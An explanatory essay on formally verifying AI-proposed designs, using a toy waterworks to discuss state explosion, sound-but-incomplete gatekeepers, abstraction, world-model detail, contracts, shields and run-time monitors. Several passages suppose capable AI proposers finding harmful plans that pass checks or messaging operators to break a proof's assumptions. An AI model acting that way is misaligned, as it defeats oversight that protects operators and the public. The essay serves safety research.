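Partial-order reduction helps when parts of a system act independently. Suppose workers have twenty maintenance tasks, and no task affects another. There are about a million combinations of finished and unfinished tasks, and about 2 × 10^18 orders in which to do them. Since every order leads to the same result, the tool can follow a single order and visit only 21 states. The method helps less with tanks that share water. If valves act one at a time, opening the valves of tanks 3 and 12 in either order has the same effect. The order matters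 for tanks 3 and 4 when tank 4 is empty, because tank 4 can pass on a unit of water only after receiving one from tank 3. Alastair Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, writes that even after the reduction, the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of concurrent components.

Symmetry reduction uses the fact that some components are interchangeable. If twenty tanks all hung from one common pipe, only the number of tanks in each state would matter. This would reduce 10^26 states to about 7 × 10^10, which a computer could examine in about a minute at a billion states per second. In a ring of tanks, symmetry reduces the number of states by at most a factor of 20. The tanks at the waterworks stand in a row, with the feed at one end and the drain at the other, so no two are interchangeable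 and symmetry doesn't reduce the number of states.

The most widely used remedy is abstraction, which replaces the model with a simpler one that still covers all its behaviour. But every remedy relies on some feature that a design may lack. Donaldson doubts that AI changes this fundamentally, since a language model cannot reduce the number of states in a system. He expects it to provide modest help, for example by adjusting a solver's settings when a check that used to pass stops working. He is much more hopeful about AI systems that write proofs, a task he considers closer to programming than to solving a worst-case search problem.

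### Verifiers that may refuse

The worst-case theorems apply to verifiers that must give the right answer about every system in some class. A gatekeeper has an easier task because it may reject safe outputs, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one. In logical terms, it must be sound but need not be complete. No theorem can rule out a sound and fast verifier, because one that rejects everything is both. The practical question is how many useful outputs a gatekeeper accepts.

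Some refusals do no harm. For example, no waterworks needs a controller that runs an unrelated program and waits for it to stop. Programmers already accept such refusals. Donaldson describes a rule in the language that web pages use to program graphics chips. Thousands of threads may have to wait for each other at a barrier, and the program can go wrong if only some reach it. The rule therefore requires browsers to reject any program that might have this fault, and programmers have to write code that passes.

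An engineer can also ask for designs that are easy to check. In the waterworks proof, the argument for each tank assumes only that the tank receives at most one unit per step. A computer could confirm this argument by checking one tank's 20 states, each with and without an incoming unit. That is 40 cases instead of 10^26, and they are enough for any number of tanks because every tank follows the same rule. Clarke and colleagues describe a tool called D-Finder that similarly uses a system's layout to rule out deadlock, in which components wait for each other forever. It checks each component on its own and then checks that the connections between components form no loop. If both checks pass, the system is free of deadlock, and the tool never has to explore the combined states. Sifakis, who presents D-Finder, expects no such shortcut for systems in general and wants researchers to look for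 particular architectures and properties that allow one.

The safety rule can also sit outside the proposer's code. A small outer program could open the valve of any tank at level 8 and otherwise follow the inner program's commands, keeping the valves shut if none arrive in time. The proof then holds for every inner program, even one whose behaviour nobody can predict. Melo and colleagues propose something similar for any AI model that always finishes its computation. A judge function checks each output, and a harmless default replaces any output that fails. They acknowledge that this takes extra computing time and may reduce accuracy, and that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also warn that approving single outputs guarantees little about an agent that runs the model in a loop. The outer rule at the waterworks avoids this problem because its invariant covers every later step.

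These restrictions can exclude good designs. Suppose a verifier tries only one invariant, "no tank is above level 8". It would reject a controller that waits until level 9 before opening a valve, even though that controller is safe for the same reason the plant with slower valves is. The town would lose one unit of storage in nine, about 11%.

Donaldson reports similar losses from GPUVerify, a tool he helped to build. It looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory location without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. GPUVerify follows only two threads at a time and assumes the others might do anything to shared memory. This made it fast enough for most programs in real benchmark collections. But it raises false alarms on programs that are free of races only because of values other threads have written. Donaldson says such programs were a minority but gives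 no rate. People could supply the missing facts by hand for some of them. He concludes that the tool was limited by its unpredictable automated reasoning, not by the size of the programs.

Timeouts can cause a related loss. In Kaulen's experiments on image classifiers, more than twice as many checks timed out after one network was widened as before. A verifier that refuses whatever it cannot settle within the time limit would have refused all of these cases. Some of them may have violated the property, so not every refusal would have been a loss.

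If a proposer can retry after a refusal and the verifier accepts a fraction p of attempts, each accepted output takes 1/p attempts on average. Its cost rises from f + c to (f + c)/p, where f now includes the time spent on failed searches. At p = 0.8 this adds 25%, and at p = 0.1 it multiplies the cost by ten. The proposer can learn from a counterexample but gets little information from a timeout. If the task has no solution that the verifier can handle, retrying does not help, and people must do without the output or accept it unproved. If p fell as more capable AI produced more complex outputs, verification would become more expensive even if the time per attempt stayed the same.

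### A claim that verification is impossible

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same theorems. The preprint claims that no engineering progress can make general AI verifiably safe. Its main theorem is that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive general system "infallibly, completely, and tractably".

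In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita distinguishes two cases. If the system can face unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is always right. If everything is finite, he uses a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. He infers that no algorithm can guarantee safety across all finite hardware configurations. He grants that safety is decidable for one fixed finite system but adds that checking it can be PSPACE-hard. He also says that, if PSPACE is larger than P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time), some of these checks need exponential time. That does not follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial time.

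The proof depends on completeness. It assumes that a verifier is sound, complete and fast, and derives a contradiction from the fact that such a verifier would decide every case correctly. A verifier that may refuse to certify a safe system is not complete, so there is no contradiction. The same applies to the preprint's use of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier based on such a system must either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates, but a gatekeeper is allowed to miss some safe systems.

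Trakhtenbrot's theorem also allows individual proofs, such as the waterworks argument, which proves safety for any finite number of tanks. It shows only that no single algorithm can settle all questions of this kind.

In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita does discuss verifiers that refuse, but he counts refusal as a failure. He considers verifiers that inspect a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and calls a verifier faithful if it accepts whenever all of that behaviour is correct. For any faithful verifier, he constructs a series of systems that behave well on the inspected inputs and badly on all others. This is a valid argument against relying on tests. He dismisses unfaithful verifiers because they are useless or reject some safe system. But rejecting a safe system reduces usefulness without reducing safety.

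He also claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a program's behaviour, but this overlooks proofs about the program itself. The waterworks proof uses one rule of the controller and covers every possible inflow sequence without running any of them.

The second half of the preprint uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every system that rewrites itself, whether the next version will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. The waterworks is a counterexample, because an AI system could rewrite the inner program every night, forever, while the outer rule stays fixed, and one proof would cover all the versions. Where no such rule exists, operators could keep the old version running until the new one passes its own check, but this would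 delay updates, and the verifier would reject some improvements.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to supervision, reasoning that an overseer weaker than the system it watches will miss some violations, while an equally capable overseer needs an overseer of its own. But a proof checker can be much simpler than whatever found the proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this in the preprint's discussion of proof-carrying code, where a system must attach a proof before it acts. The verifier "remains fast and tractable", but the system cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

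No verifier for unrestricted programs can accept every safe output, so a capable proposer may find safe, valuable designs that the verifier cannot prove safe. The theorems do not establish what share of useful designs this affects, or whether that share grows as proposers improve. Engineers would have to measure this for each kind of task by recording which designs the verifier rejects and how much worse the accepted alternatives are.

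## Choosing how detailed the world model should be

An engineer who uses abstraction to shrink the state space has to decide which details to drop, and needs a reason to think that a proof about the simpler model also holds for the detailed one. The specification partly determines which details to keep. For example, "No tank ever overflows" requires the model to include water levels but not water temperature. For the remaining details, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a more abstract model can be easier to verify but may predict less accurately.

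### When a proof about a simple model carries over

A system of ten tanks, each with ten levels and two valve positions, has about 10^13 states. If the engineer merges the levels into three bands, low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 7) and high (8 and 9), each tank has six states and the system has 6^10, or about 6 × 10^7. At a billion states per second, the check takes 0.06 seconds instead of about 3 hours.

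The merged model must allow everything the detailed model allows, so whenever a tank can move from one level to another, the merged model needs a step between the corresponding bands. For example, a middle tank must be able to become high, because a tank can rise from 7 to 8, and must also be able to stay middle, because a tank can rise from 5 to 6. Every run of the detailed model then has a matching run in the merged one, so if no run of the merged model overflows, no run of the detailed model does either. Specialists say that the merged model simulates the detailed one, and call it an over-approximation because it may allow runs that the detailed model does not.

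The proof succeeds with these bands because the controller always opens the valve of a high tank and every other tank has room for another unit.

The argument works only for claims about all runs. Suppose the engineer wants to show that the operators can fill tank 3 before the evening. The merged model might contain a run that fills it, but that run could be one of the extra ones.

Extra runs also cause false alarms. Suppose the engineer had moved one boundary by one level, giving the bands 0 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, and the tool merges the levels in the controller's rule separately from those in the plant's rules. The controller may keep the valve shut at level 7, so the merged model must allow a high tank with a shut valve. But a high tank might also be at level 9, where a shut valve leads to an overflow. The tool therefore reports an overflow instead of proving that there is none, even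 though the overflow cannot happen because the controller never shuts the valve at level 9.

Merging also doesn't stop the number of states from growing exponentially, because each extra tank multiplies it by six. Twenty tanks would take about 42 days to check, and thirty would take about 7 million years.

### Letting counterexamples choose the detail

Finding a good abstraction by hand takes creativity and insight. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, automated the search with a loop:

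1. Build a coarse model that over-approximates the detailed one.
2. Check the coarse model. If it contains no violation, the detailed model has none either, and the tool stops.
3. Otherwise, replay the violation in the detailed model. If it can happen there, the tool reports a real error and stops.
4. If the replay gets stuck, split the merged state where it got stuck and return to step 2.

The false alarm at the waterworks involved a tank in the band 7 to 9 with its valve shut. In the detailed model, such a tank must be at level 7. One more unit takes it to 8, which is not an overflow, so the replay cannot continue. The tool then splits the band into 7 on its own and 8 to 9. Each tank now has four bands and eight states, so ten tanks have about 10^9 states. The second check succeeds and takes about a second.

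Three well-placed bands would have needed one-eighteenth as many states. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a false alarm is NP-hard, so a tool can't generally be expected to find the best split quickly. Their tool uses a fast method that finds a good split but not always the best one. They tried it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells) that two other model checkers had failed to handle. The tool simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, needed three refinements and found a subtle error.

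If the detailed model has finitely many states, the loop must end, because each round separates some states that the tool had merged. In the worst case, it ends only after rebuilding the detailed model. With infinitely many states, it may never end. For example, two meters on the same pipe count the units that pass, without an upper limit, and an alarm sounds if their readings differ. The readings are always equal, so the alarm never sounds.

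Suppose the tool starts by distinguishing only "zero" from "more than zero". After one unit, both readings are "more than zero", which would allow readings of 1 and 2, so the tool reports a false alarm. It then splits off the value 1, but the same thing happens after two units with "more than one", and this can go on forever. The condition "the two readings are equal" would rule out all these false alarms, but a tool that splits each meter's range separately never finds it. Clarke and colleagues let their tool track conditions that relate several variables, such as x < y, which helps in cases like this. However, no method of choosing conditions can work for every infinite system, because the problem is undecidable.

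In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)*, König, Rensink and colleagues (2025) applied the refinement loop to a program that appends items to linked lists. The first violation it found was real, because the researchers' description of the starting lists had allowed a malformed one. After they fixed the description, the tool raised one false alarm, added one condition and proved that the lists stay well formed however many items the program appends. But the prototype could analyse only very small examples, mainly because it had to decide whether one logical condition implies another, which is undecidable in general.

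### The cost of continuous quantities

The ten-level tank is already an abstraction, since real water levels vary continuously. For continuous systems, engineers often use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It assigns each state the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from that state onwards, assuming the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. For a tank, the margin is the distance between the water and the rim. States with a positive margin are safe. Engineers have used the method to analyse collision avoidance, platoons of vehicles and the administration of anaesthetics.

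The usual way to compute these numbers is to lay a grid over all possible states and work backwards in time. At each grid point, the tool tries the possible control actions and disturbances, looks up the number at the state they lead to, and keeps the smaller of that number and the current margin. A grid with M points for each of n continuous quantities has M^n points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) uses 101 points per quantity, which gives more than 10^12 points for six quantities. The table extends this calculation.

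| Continuous quantities | Grid points | Storage at 8 bytes per point | One backward step at a billion points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 10^6 | 8 MB | 1 millisecond |
| 6 | about 10^12 | 8.5 TB | 18 minutes |
| 10 | about 10^20 | about 900 million TB | 3,500 years |

A car moving on a flat surface needs three quantities, two for position and one for heading. A drone needs about twelve, for position, velocity, orientation and rotation, and a system of ten tanks needs ten. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five quantities, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) gives the same figure. Faster computers barely raise this limit, because each extra quantity multiplies the work by 101. Greater precision also adds work, since with ten quantities,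 halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of grid points by about 1,000.

Engineers can handle more than five quantities by accepting restrictions on the model. According to *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018), some methods scale better but require linear or affine equations, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the quantities, possibly plus a constant. Water leaves a tank at a rate that grows with the square root of its depth, so a linear model has to cover this curve with a band between two straight lines. A wider band causes more false alarms.

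The engineer can also split the system. Chen and Tomlin show that if the parts of a system do not affect each other, solving each part separately gives the exact answer for the whole. The tanks do affect each other, because water flows from one to the next, but the engineer can treat the inflow to each tank as a disturbance that may take any value up to the maximum, as in the tank-by-tank check of the ten-level model. This over-approximation replaces one grid of 10^20 points with ten grids of 101 points. It is enough to rule out overflows, but not to prove that the last tank always has water for the evening, because that depends on what the other tanks release.

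A third method, DeepReach, trains a neural network to estimate the safety numbers without storing a grid. It can handle more quantities, but the network's estimates may be wrong, so the engineer needs separate evidence that they are safe to rely on.

### Whether capable proposers need more detailed models

Simulation connects a simple model to a detailed one, but the detailed model can also leave things out, such as the pressure that could burst the waterworks' pipes. If better proposers are more likely to find plans that exploit such omissions, the model has to become more detailed as they improve.

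To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in 10,000 controllers that pass the check saves money by straining the pipes, and that these are the cheapest to run. A proposer that compares ten passing controllers and submits the cheapest will submit a harmful one about 0.1% of the time. A proposer that compares 100,000 will do so more than 99.99% of the time. The world model and the verifier are the same in both cases, and neither proposer intends any harm.

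Adding the missing detail would require much more computation. Three pressure bands per tank would raise the merged model from 6 × 10^7 to about 4 × 10^12 states, and the time for the check from 0.06 seconds to about an hour. On a grid with 101 points per variable, adding a pressure reading for each of ten tanks would raise the total number of points from about 10^20 to about 10^40. If each generation of proposers forced engineers to add a few more quantities, the computation needed for exhaustive methods would grow exponentially with the number of generations.

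Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI is capable enough to be dangerous, it should also be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. They reason that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires predicting the world well. But an AI system's ability to predict may be spread over billions of parameters that nobody can read or use in a proof. A safety model also has to cover every plan the proposer might submit, while a planner needs to predict only what follows from its own plan.

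Another response is to limit the proposer's choice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests proving that a solution is both correct and unique. The proposer could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it could not hide anything in its choice between acceptable solutions. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, the verifier could still limit the proposer's freedom. In the invented example, a proposer that had to choose from eight passing controllers drawn at random would find a harmful one among them less than 0.1% of the time, but the chosen controller would be more expensive. Uniqueness alone would not help if the task were "find the cheapest controller that never overflows", since the unique answer might be one that strains the pipes.

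How much detail a world model needs also depends on what the AI's output can affect. A controller that can only move ten valves, each at a limited speed, can cause harm in far fewer ways than an agent that can also send messages and order parts. Nobody appears to have measured how the required detail grows with capability, and a model of a fixed plant with a narrow interface may need little more detail than it does now. Growth is more plausible for open-ended tasks, where more capable AIs also get more ways to act.

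### Dickson's critique and the replies

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that this problem is already insurmountable for the threats that matter most. One of its main examples is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it will never produce anything harmful. Dickson thinks predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, so simulating one year of its life would take about 10^18 times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple. If computing power doubled every year, reaching that level would take about 60 years.

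The simulation would also need data about its starting state. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson concludes that we should expect, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

The main reply is that a safety proof does not need an exact simulation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests asking only whether a virus can enter a human cell. To answer that, one would pair every protein that the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect anyone. This conservative model needs no data about a particular body, just as the waterworks proof needs to know only that no tank starts above level 8.

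This is a good answer to the claim that everything must be simulated, but it has problems of its own. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the essay admits that it is too hard for current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers biological modelling of this kind wildly beyond the state of the art, since it would involve quantum chemistry and biologists do not know what about 40% of human RNA is. The model also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and a test for viral entry would miss it. A capable proposer looking for a harmful sequence that passes the check would have a reason to use that route. (It may be better to prove something narrower, such as that the machine refuses a fixed list of known pathogens,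 which needs no model of the body.)

People are harder still to model conservatively. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety for all of them, without predicting which will occur. At the waterworks, the safest such model would include an operator shutting any valve at any time. No controller is safe under that model, because an operator could hold a valve shut until its tank overflows. If the model assumes that operators override each valve at most once before the next approval, the proof works again, since a tank at level 8 would rise only to 9. But this is an assumption about people, and a proposer that can message the operators could make it false. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another, on a copy of the same essay,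 calls the idea that such approximations could be both sound and informative "risible".

Proponents therefore recommend limiting the approach to domains that scientists understand well and where small errors do not grow chaotically. They hope to cover a wide range of tasks by using the same workflow to build many narrow applications. This would make the problem more manageable, but each new domain adds another M to the total cost.

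They also rely on run-time monitors, which can check whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold. That makes monitors useful even with a guarantee, although a sceptical commenter who thinks monitoring is an excellent idea says it would be pointless if people really had one. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car validated for certain levels of visibility. The car has to detect when visibility drops below them and assess what this means for safety.

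Monitoring also takes much less computation than modelling. A pressure gauge with an upper limit needs one comparison per reading, while adding pressure to the model could multiply its size by thousands. But the gauge helps only if someone thought to install it and the plant can react in time. A pressure surge can damage a pipe within seconds, so checking once a minute would be too slow. For surges like this, the plant needs a device that limits pressure automatically, or a model that includes pressure.

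AI could make detailed models easier to write. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that AI assistants will draft parts of a model, suggest edits and point out surprising consequences, while people keep the final say. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as probabilistic programs, but say getting these programs to predict accurately is one of the main difficulties. Learning a model directly from data would take even less human effort. According to Zou, such models are often good at prediction but usually lack explicit assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal relationships, which a safety argument needs. A more detailed model also has more assumptions for people to review.

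One supporter of provably safe AI, replying to Dickson, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but drew different conclusions, partly because AI systems will probably become much better at mathematics. That improvement would help them search for proofs and abstractions, but it would not provide missing biological data.

### What engineers have modelled so far

Real systems mix several kinds of behaviour. At the waterworks, the controller's code runs in discrete steps, water levels and pressure change continuously, and the town's demand is partly random. Engineers have separate languages for modelling these, such as hybrid automata, differential equations and Markov processes. In the 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme, Ammann argues that choosing one of them would limit the possible applications. The programme aims for a common foundation for writing and combining models in all of these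 languages.

This foundation should also not be limited to finite or discrete models, as is usual. The thesis requires only that the set of states be σ-compact, which roughly means that a countable list of bounded pieces can cover it. For example, the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover the whole number line. The foundation should also handle two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Knightian uncertainty gives only a range, such as an inflow between zero and one unit, and a proof must hold for every value in that range. A specification could set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

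These are goals, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. A common language would make it easier to add pressure to the waterworks model, but it would not by itself make the larger model easier to check. Ammann accepts that directly proving a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and hopes AI systems can find compact certificates for such cases.

Formal verification has so far succeeded mostly in software and hardware, where engineers design the system and can therefore know its rules. Ammann's main example is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, among them a manned helicopter. This is strong evidence about the software, but the proofs did not cover how the helicopter flies.

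Fewer examples involve physical models. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft and self-driving car controllers for which engineers wrote world models by hand, and say that this works where the environment is known or controllable. Dickson replies that the models in self-driving cars are rough approximations and that no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Both can be right, because a proof can cover a controller's response to modelled traffic without covering everything that happens on a road. A model that meets a weaker standard is often good enough in practice. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most human players. But nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error, so a proof about the simulated robot would not carry over to the real one.

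Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious option is a world model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. They expect the computation to be immense and suggest building such models in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They would also allow stricter models for sensors than for social behaviour within one system. For climate, epidemics and the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof would then show that the parts of a model do not contradict each other, and people would still have to judge whether the model matches the world.

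## Choosing which safety properties to prove

Once the engineer has a world model, the effort of verification depends heavily on how much the specification requires. Proving that the waterworks controller never crashes takes fairly little effort, but proving that it does exactly what the town wants takes a lot, and somebody would first have to write down what the town wants.

### From crash freedom to full correctness

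The table lists four common kinds of property, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Property | At the waterworks | What the proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| No crashes | The controller never divides by zero or reads memory outside its list of tank levels | The controller's code |
| Isolation | The program that draws charts for the office cannot change a valve setting | The operating system and the hardware's memory protection |
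| Physical limits | No tank overflows | The controller's rule for the valves and a model of the water |
| Full functional correctness | Every command matches a complete description of what the controller should do | All of the code, against the whole description |

The order is only rough. A tank can overflow if the controller crashes, so a proof about water levels usually has to include crash freedom. Proving isolation can take a lot of work because the proof covers the operating system, but it protects every program that runs on that system.

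*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) ranks verification methods in a similar way. Type systems, the rules a compiler uses to exclude certain errors, can handle as much code as people can write, but they guarantee little. Proof assistants can establish full correctness, but they needed experts with doctorates and had only reached programs of about 100,000 lines. Facebook's tool INFER is near the low-effort end. It analysed all the code of the company's phone apps in four hours and a single change in less than ten minutes, so developers could run it on every change, but it proved only that certain memory errors and resource leaks were absent. These figures predate AI provers.

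Some of the extra work in proving full correctness comes from the specification. A compiler's specification is short because the compiled program only has to behave like the original. Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can state concisely what it means for an operating-system kernel to be correct. They advise verifying the code on which everything else depends, such as kernels, compilers and cryptography, and leaving most other software unverified.

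Weaker properties have another advantage when an AI system writes the code. "No tank overflows" applies to every controller the system might write for this plant, so people write and review it once. A full description of correct behaviour may differ for each new controller. In the formula M + k(f + c) + ur, a weak property lets many outputs share one M.

### Proving each tank separately

The waterworks proof looked at one tank at a time, which engineers have turned into a general method. They give each part of a system a contract, which combines an assumption about what the rest of the system does to that part with a guarantee about what the part does. The contract for tank 4 assumes that at most one unit flows in per step. It guarantees that the tank never overflows and passes on at most one unit per step. The proof has two steps:

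1. Check each tank against its contract, which takes the same 40 cases as the earlier tank-by-tank check.
2. Check that the contracts fit together. Tank 3 guarantees that it passes on at most one unit, which is what tank 4 assumes, and so on along the row. The width of the feed pipe covers the first tank.

If the proposer writes a different rule for each tank, ten tanks need about 400 cases, whereas the joint model has about 10^13 states. An eleventh tank adds another 40 cases. If the proposer later changes the rule for tank 3, the engineer has to repeat only that tank's 40 cases.

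Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose ten tanks stand in a ring with no outside feed, and water that spills from a full tank reaches the next tank one step later. Tank 4 now receives at most one unit only if tank 3 has not overflowed, which depends on tank 2, and so on around the ring to tank 4 itself. The argument still works if it proceeds one time step at a time. If no tank has overflowed so far, no spilled water arrives in this step, so each tank receives at most one unit and none overflows. The same reasoning applies to the next step.

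Here the contracts are easy to guess. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that designing contracts is much harder than using existing ones, especially when the reasoning is circular. They automate the search for contracts in networks of linear systems whose parts affect each other only weakly.

Contracts can include probabilities too. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) splits a neural controller's task into stages. In each stage, the system has to reach a target region while avoiding a dangerous one, and the method proves a lower bound on the probability of success. The bound for the whole task weakens as stages are added. If a task has ten stages in a row, each at least 99% likely to succeed, the overall bound is only about 90%. Much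 of the method therefore consists of tightening the bounds for single stages.

### What separate proofs miss

Suppose the town adds a tap to each of the ten tanks, and all the taps feed one water main. Each tap draws at most one unit per step, and the main can carry four. Taps only take water out, so every tank still meets its contract and none overflows. But the main bursts if five or more taps are open at once, which happens in 638 of the 1,024 possible combinations of open and closed taps, and checking the tanks one at a time can't reveal this.

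The engineer could allow each tap to open only at fixed times, so that no more than four are ever open at once. The separate proofs would then cover the main as well, but a tank could not draw water at a time that the others left unused. A better solution is a small program that hands out four permits, with a contract that no tap opens without one. That program is easy to prove correct because there are only five cases, for zero to four permits in use, but someone must first notice that the taps share a pipe.

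Totals over time cause a similar problem. Suppose the town's licence allows it to draw 5,000 units a day. With one step per minute, a main that carries four units in every step delivers 5,760 a day, which breaks the licence even though each step is within its limit. The engineer has to add a counter that shuts the taps when the total reaches 5,000. The counter needs its own small proof, which does not have to consider the water levels.

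### Blocking unsafe actions while the system runs

Engineers can put a verified device between the controller and the plant instead of proving that the controller is safe. A simple example is the outer rule that opens any valve at level 8, whatever the inner program commands. When the right rule is less obvious, a computer can derive it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls the result a shield.

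Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An AI system learns when to open the inflow valve so as to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 flow out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield takes four steps to build:

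1. The engineer writes the specification as an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that enters an error state when the system breaks a rule.
2. A second automaton describes the water and allows every change of level that the flow limits permit.
3. The computer combines the two into a game, here with 602 states, in which an imaginary opponent chooses the flows and the controller chooses the valve setting.
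4. It then finds all the states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield permits an action only if the action is certain to lead to one of these states.

The finished shield keeps the valve from opening above level 93. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres in that time, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank to its limit. When the water gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds and 3 litres can drain away in that time.

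The shield either gives the AI system a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden action with a safe one. The 602 states do not describe the AI system or the heater whose energy use it is learning to reduce. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the effort of building a shield depends on the specification and a very coarse model, and that irrelevant parts of the plant do not add to it. The guarantee still depends on that model, and would no longer hold if 3 litres per second flowed in.

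*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates most of this work for small simulated worlds. Its tool generates the model from the simulation and computes the shield once, before training. The tool can also account for an adversary that tries to catch the agent. A real waterworks has no simulation code that is guaranteed to be accurate, so the engineer would still have to build and justify the model.

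For continuous quantities, engineers often use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from danger. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars in mind, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives a compact version. Let x be the water level in a tank with its rim at 9, and let h(x) = 9 − x be the room that is left. The tank is safe as long as h is at least 0. The method requires that at every moment

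dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The room may shrink, but more and more slowly as the tank fills. With α = 0.5 per minute, the level may rise by 2 units per minute at level 5, by half a unit at level 8 and not at all at level 9.

Suppose the feed delivers up to one unit per minute and the valve lets out u. The condition then becomes u ≥ 1 − 0.5(9 − x). Below level 7 the condition allows any valve setting, and at level 8 it requires u to be at least 0.5. If the main controller outputs 0.2 at level 8, a filter changes this to 0.5, the nearest permitted value. The filter evaluates one inequality per decision and needs no grid of states.

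The filter's condition can also be impossible to satisfy. If the valve can release only 0.8 units per minute, no valve setting satisfies the condition once the level is above 8.6. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts in advance for linear systems, including those that no choice of α can remove. The tank has one of these, because a steady feed of one unit per minute will eventually overflow it, however early the valve opens.

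### Backup controllers

In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Then an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce designs in which a monitor watches an unverified main controller (here the pilot, whom nobody could have verified) and a backup takes over when necessary.

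The monitor has to act before a failure becomes unavoidable. A car that travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, so the monitor must never let it get closer than that to a wall at this speed.

Take the waterworks after the town has fitted the slower valves, which respond one step late. The backup controller simply opens every valve and keeps it open. For each tank, the monitor then works as follows:

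1. It receives a command from the main controller and computes the state after one step, assuming that a unit of water arrives.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup controller until the tank is in a state known to be safe for good, here any level up to 9 with the valve open.
3. If the simulated tank never overflows, the plant carries out the command. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

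Suppose the main controller commands a valve to stay shut when the tank is at level 7. The tank would rise to 8, the backup would order the valve to open, and the level would reach 9 while the valve responded and then stay there, so the monitor accepts the command. At level 8, the same command would let the tank rise to 9 and then receive another unit before the valve could open, so the monitor rejects it and the valve opens at 8. Every accepted command leaves the plant in a state from which the backup can still keep it safe, so the plant stays safe as long as the model is accurate.

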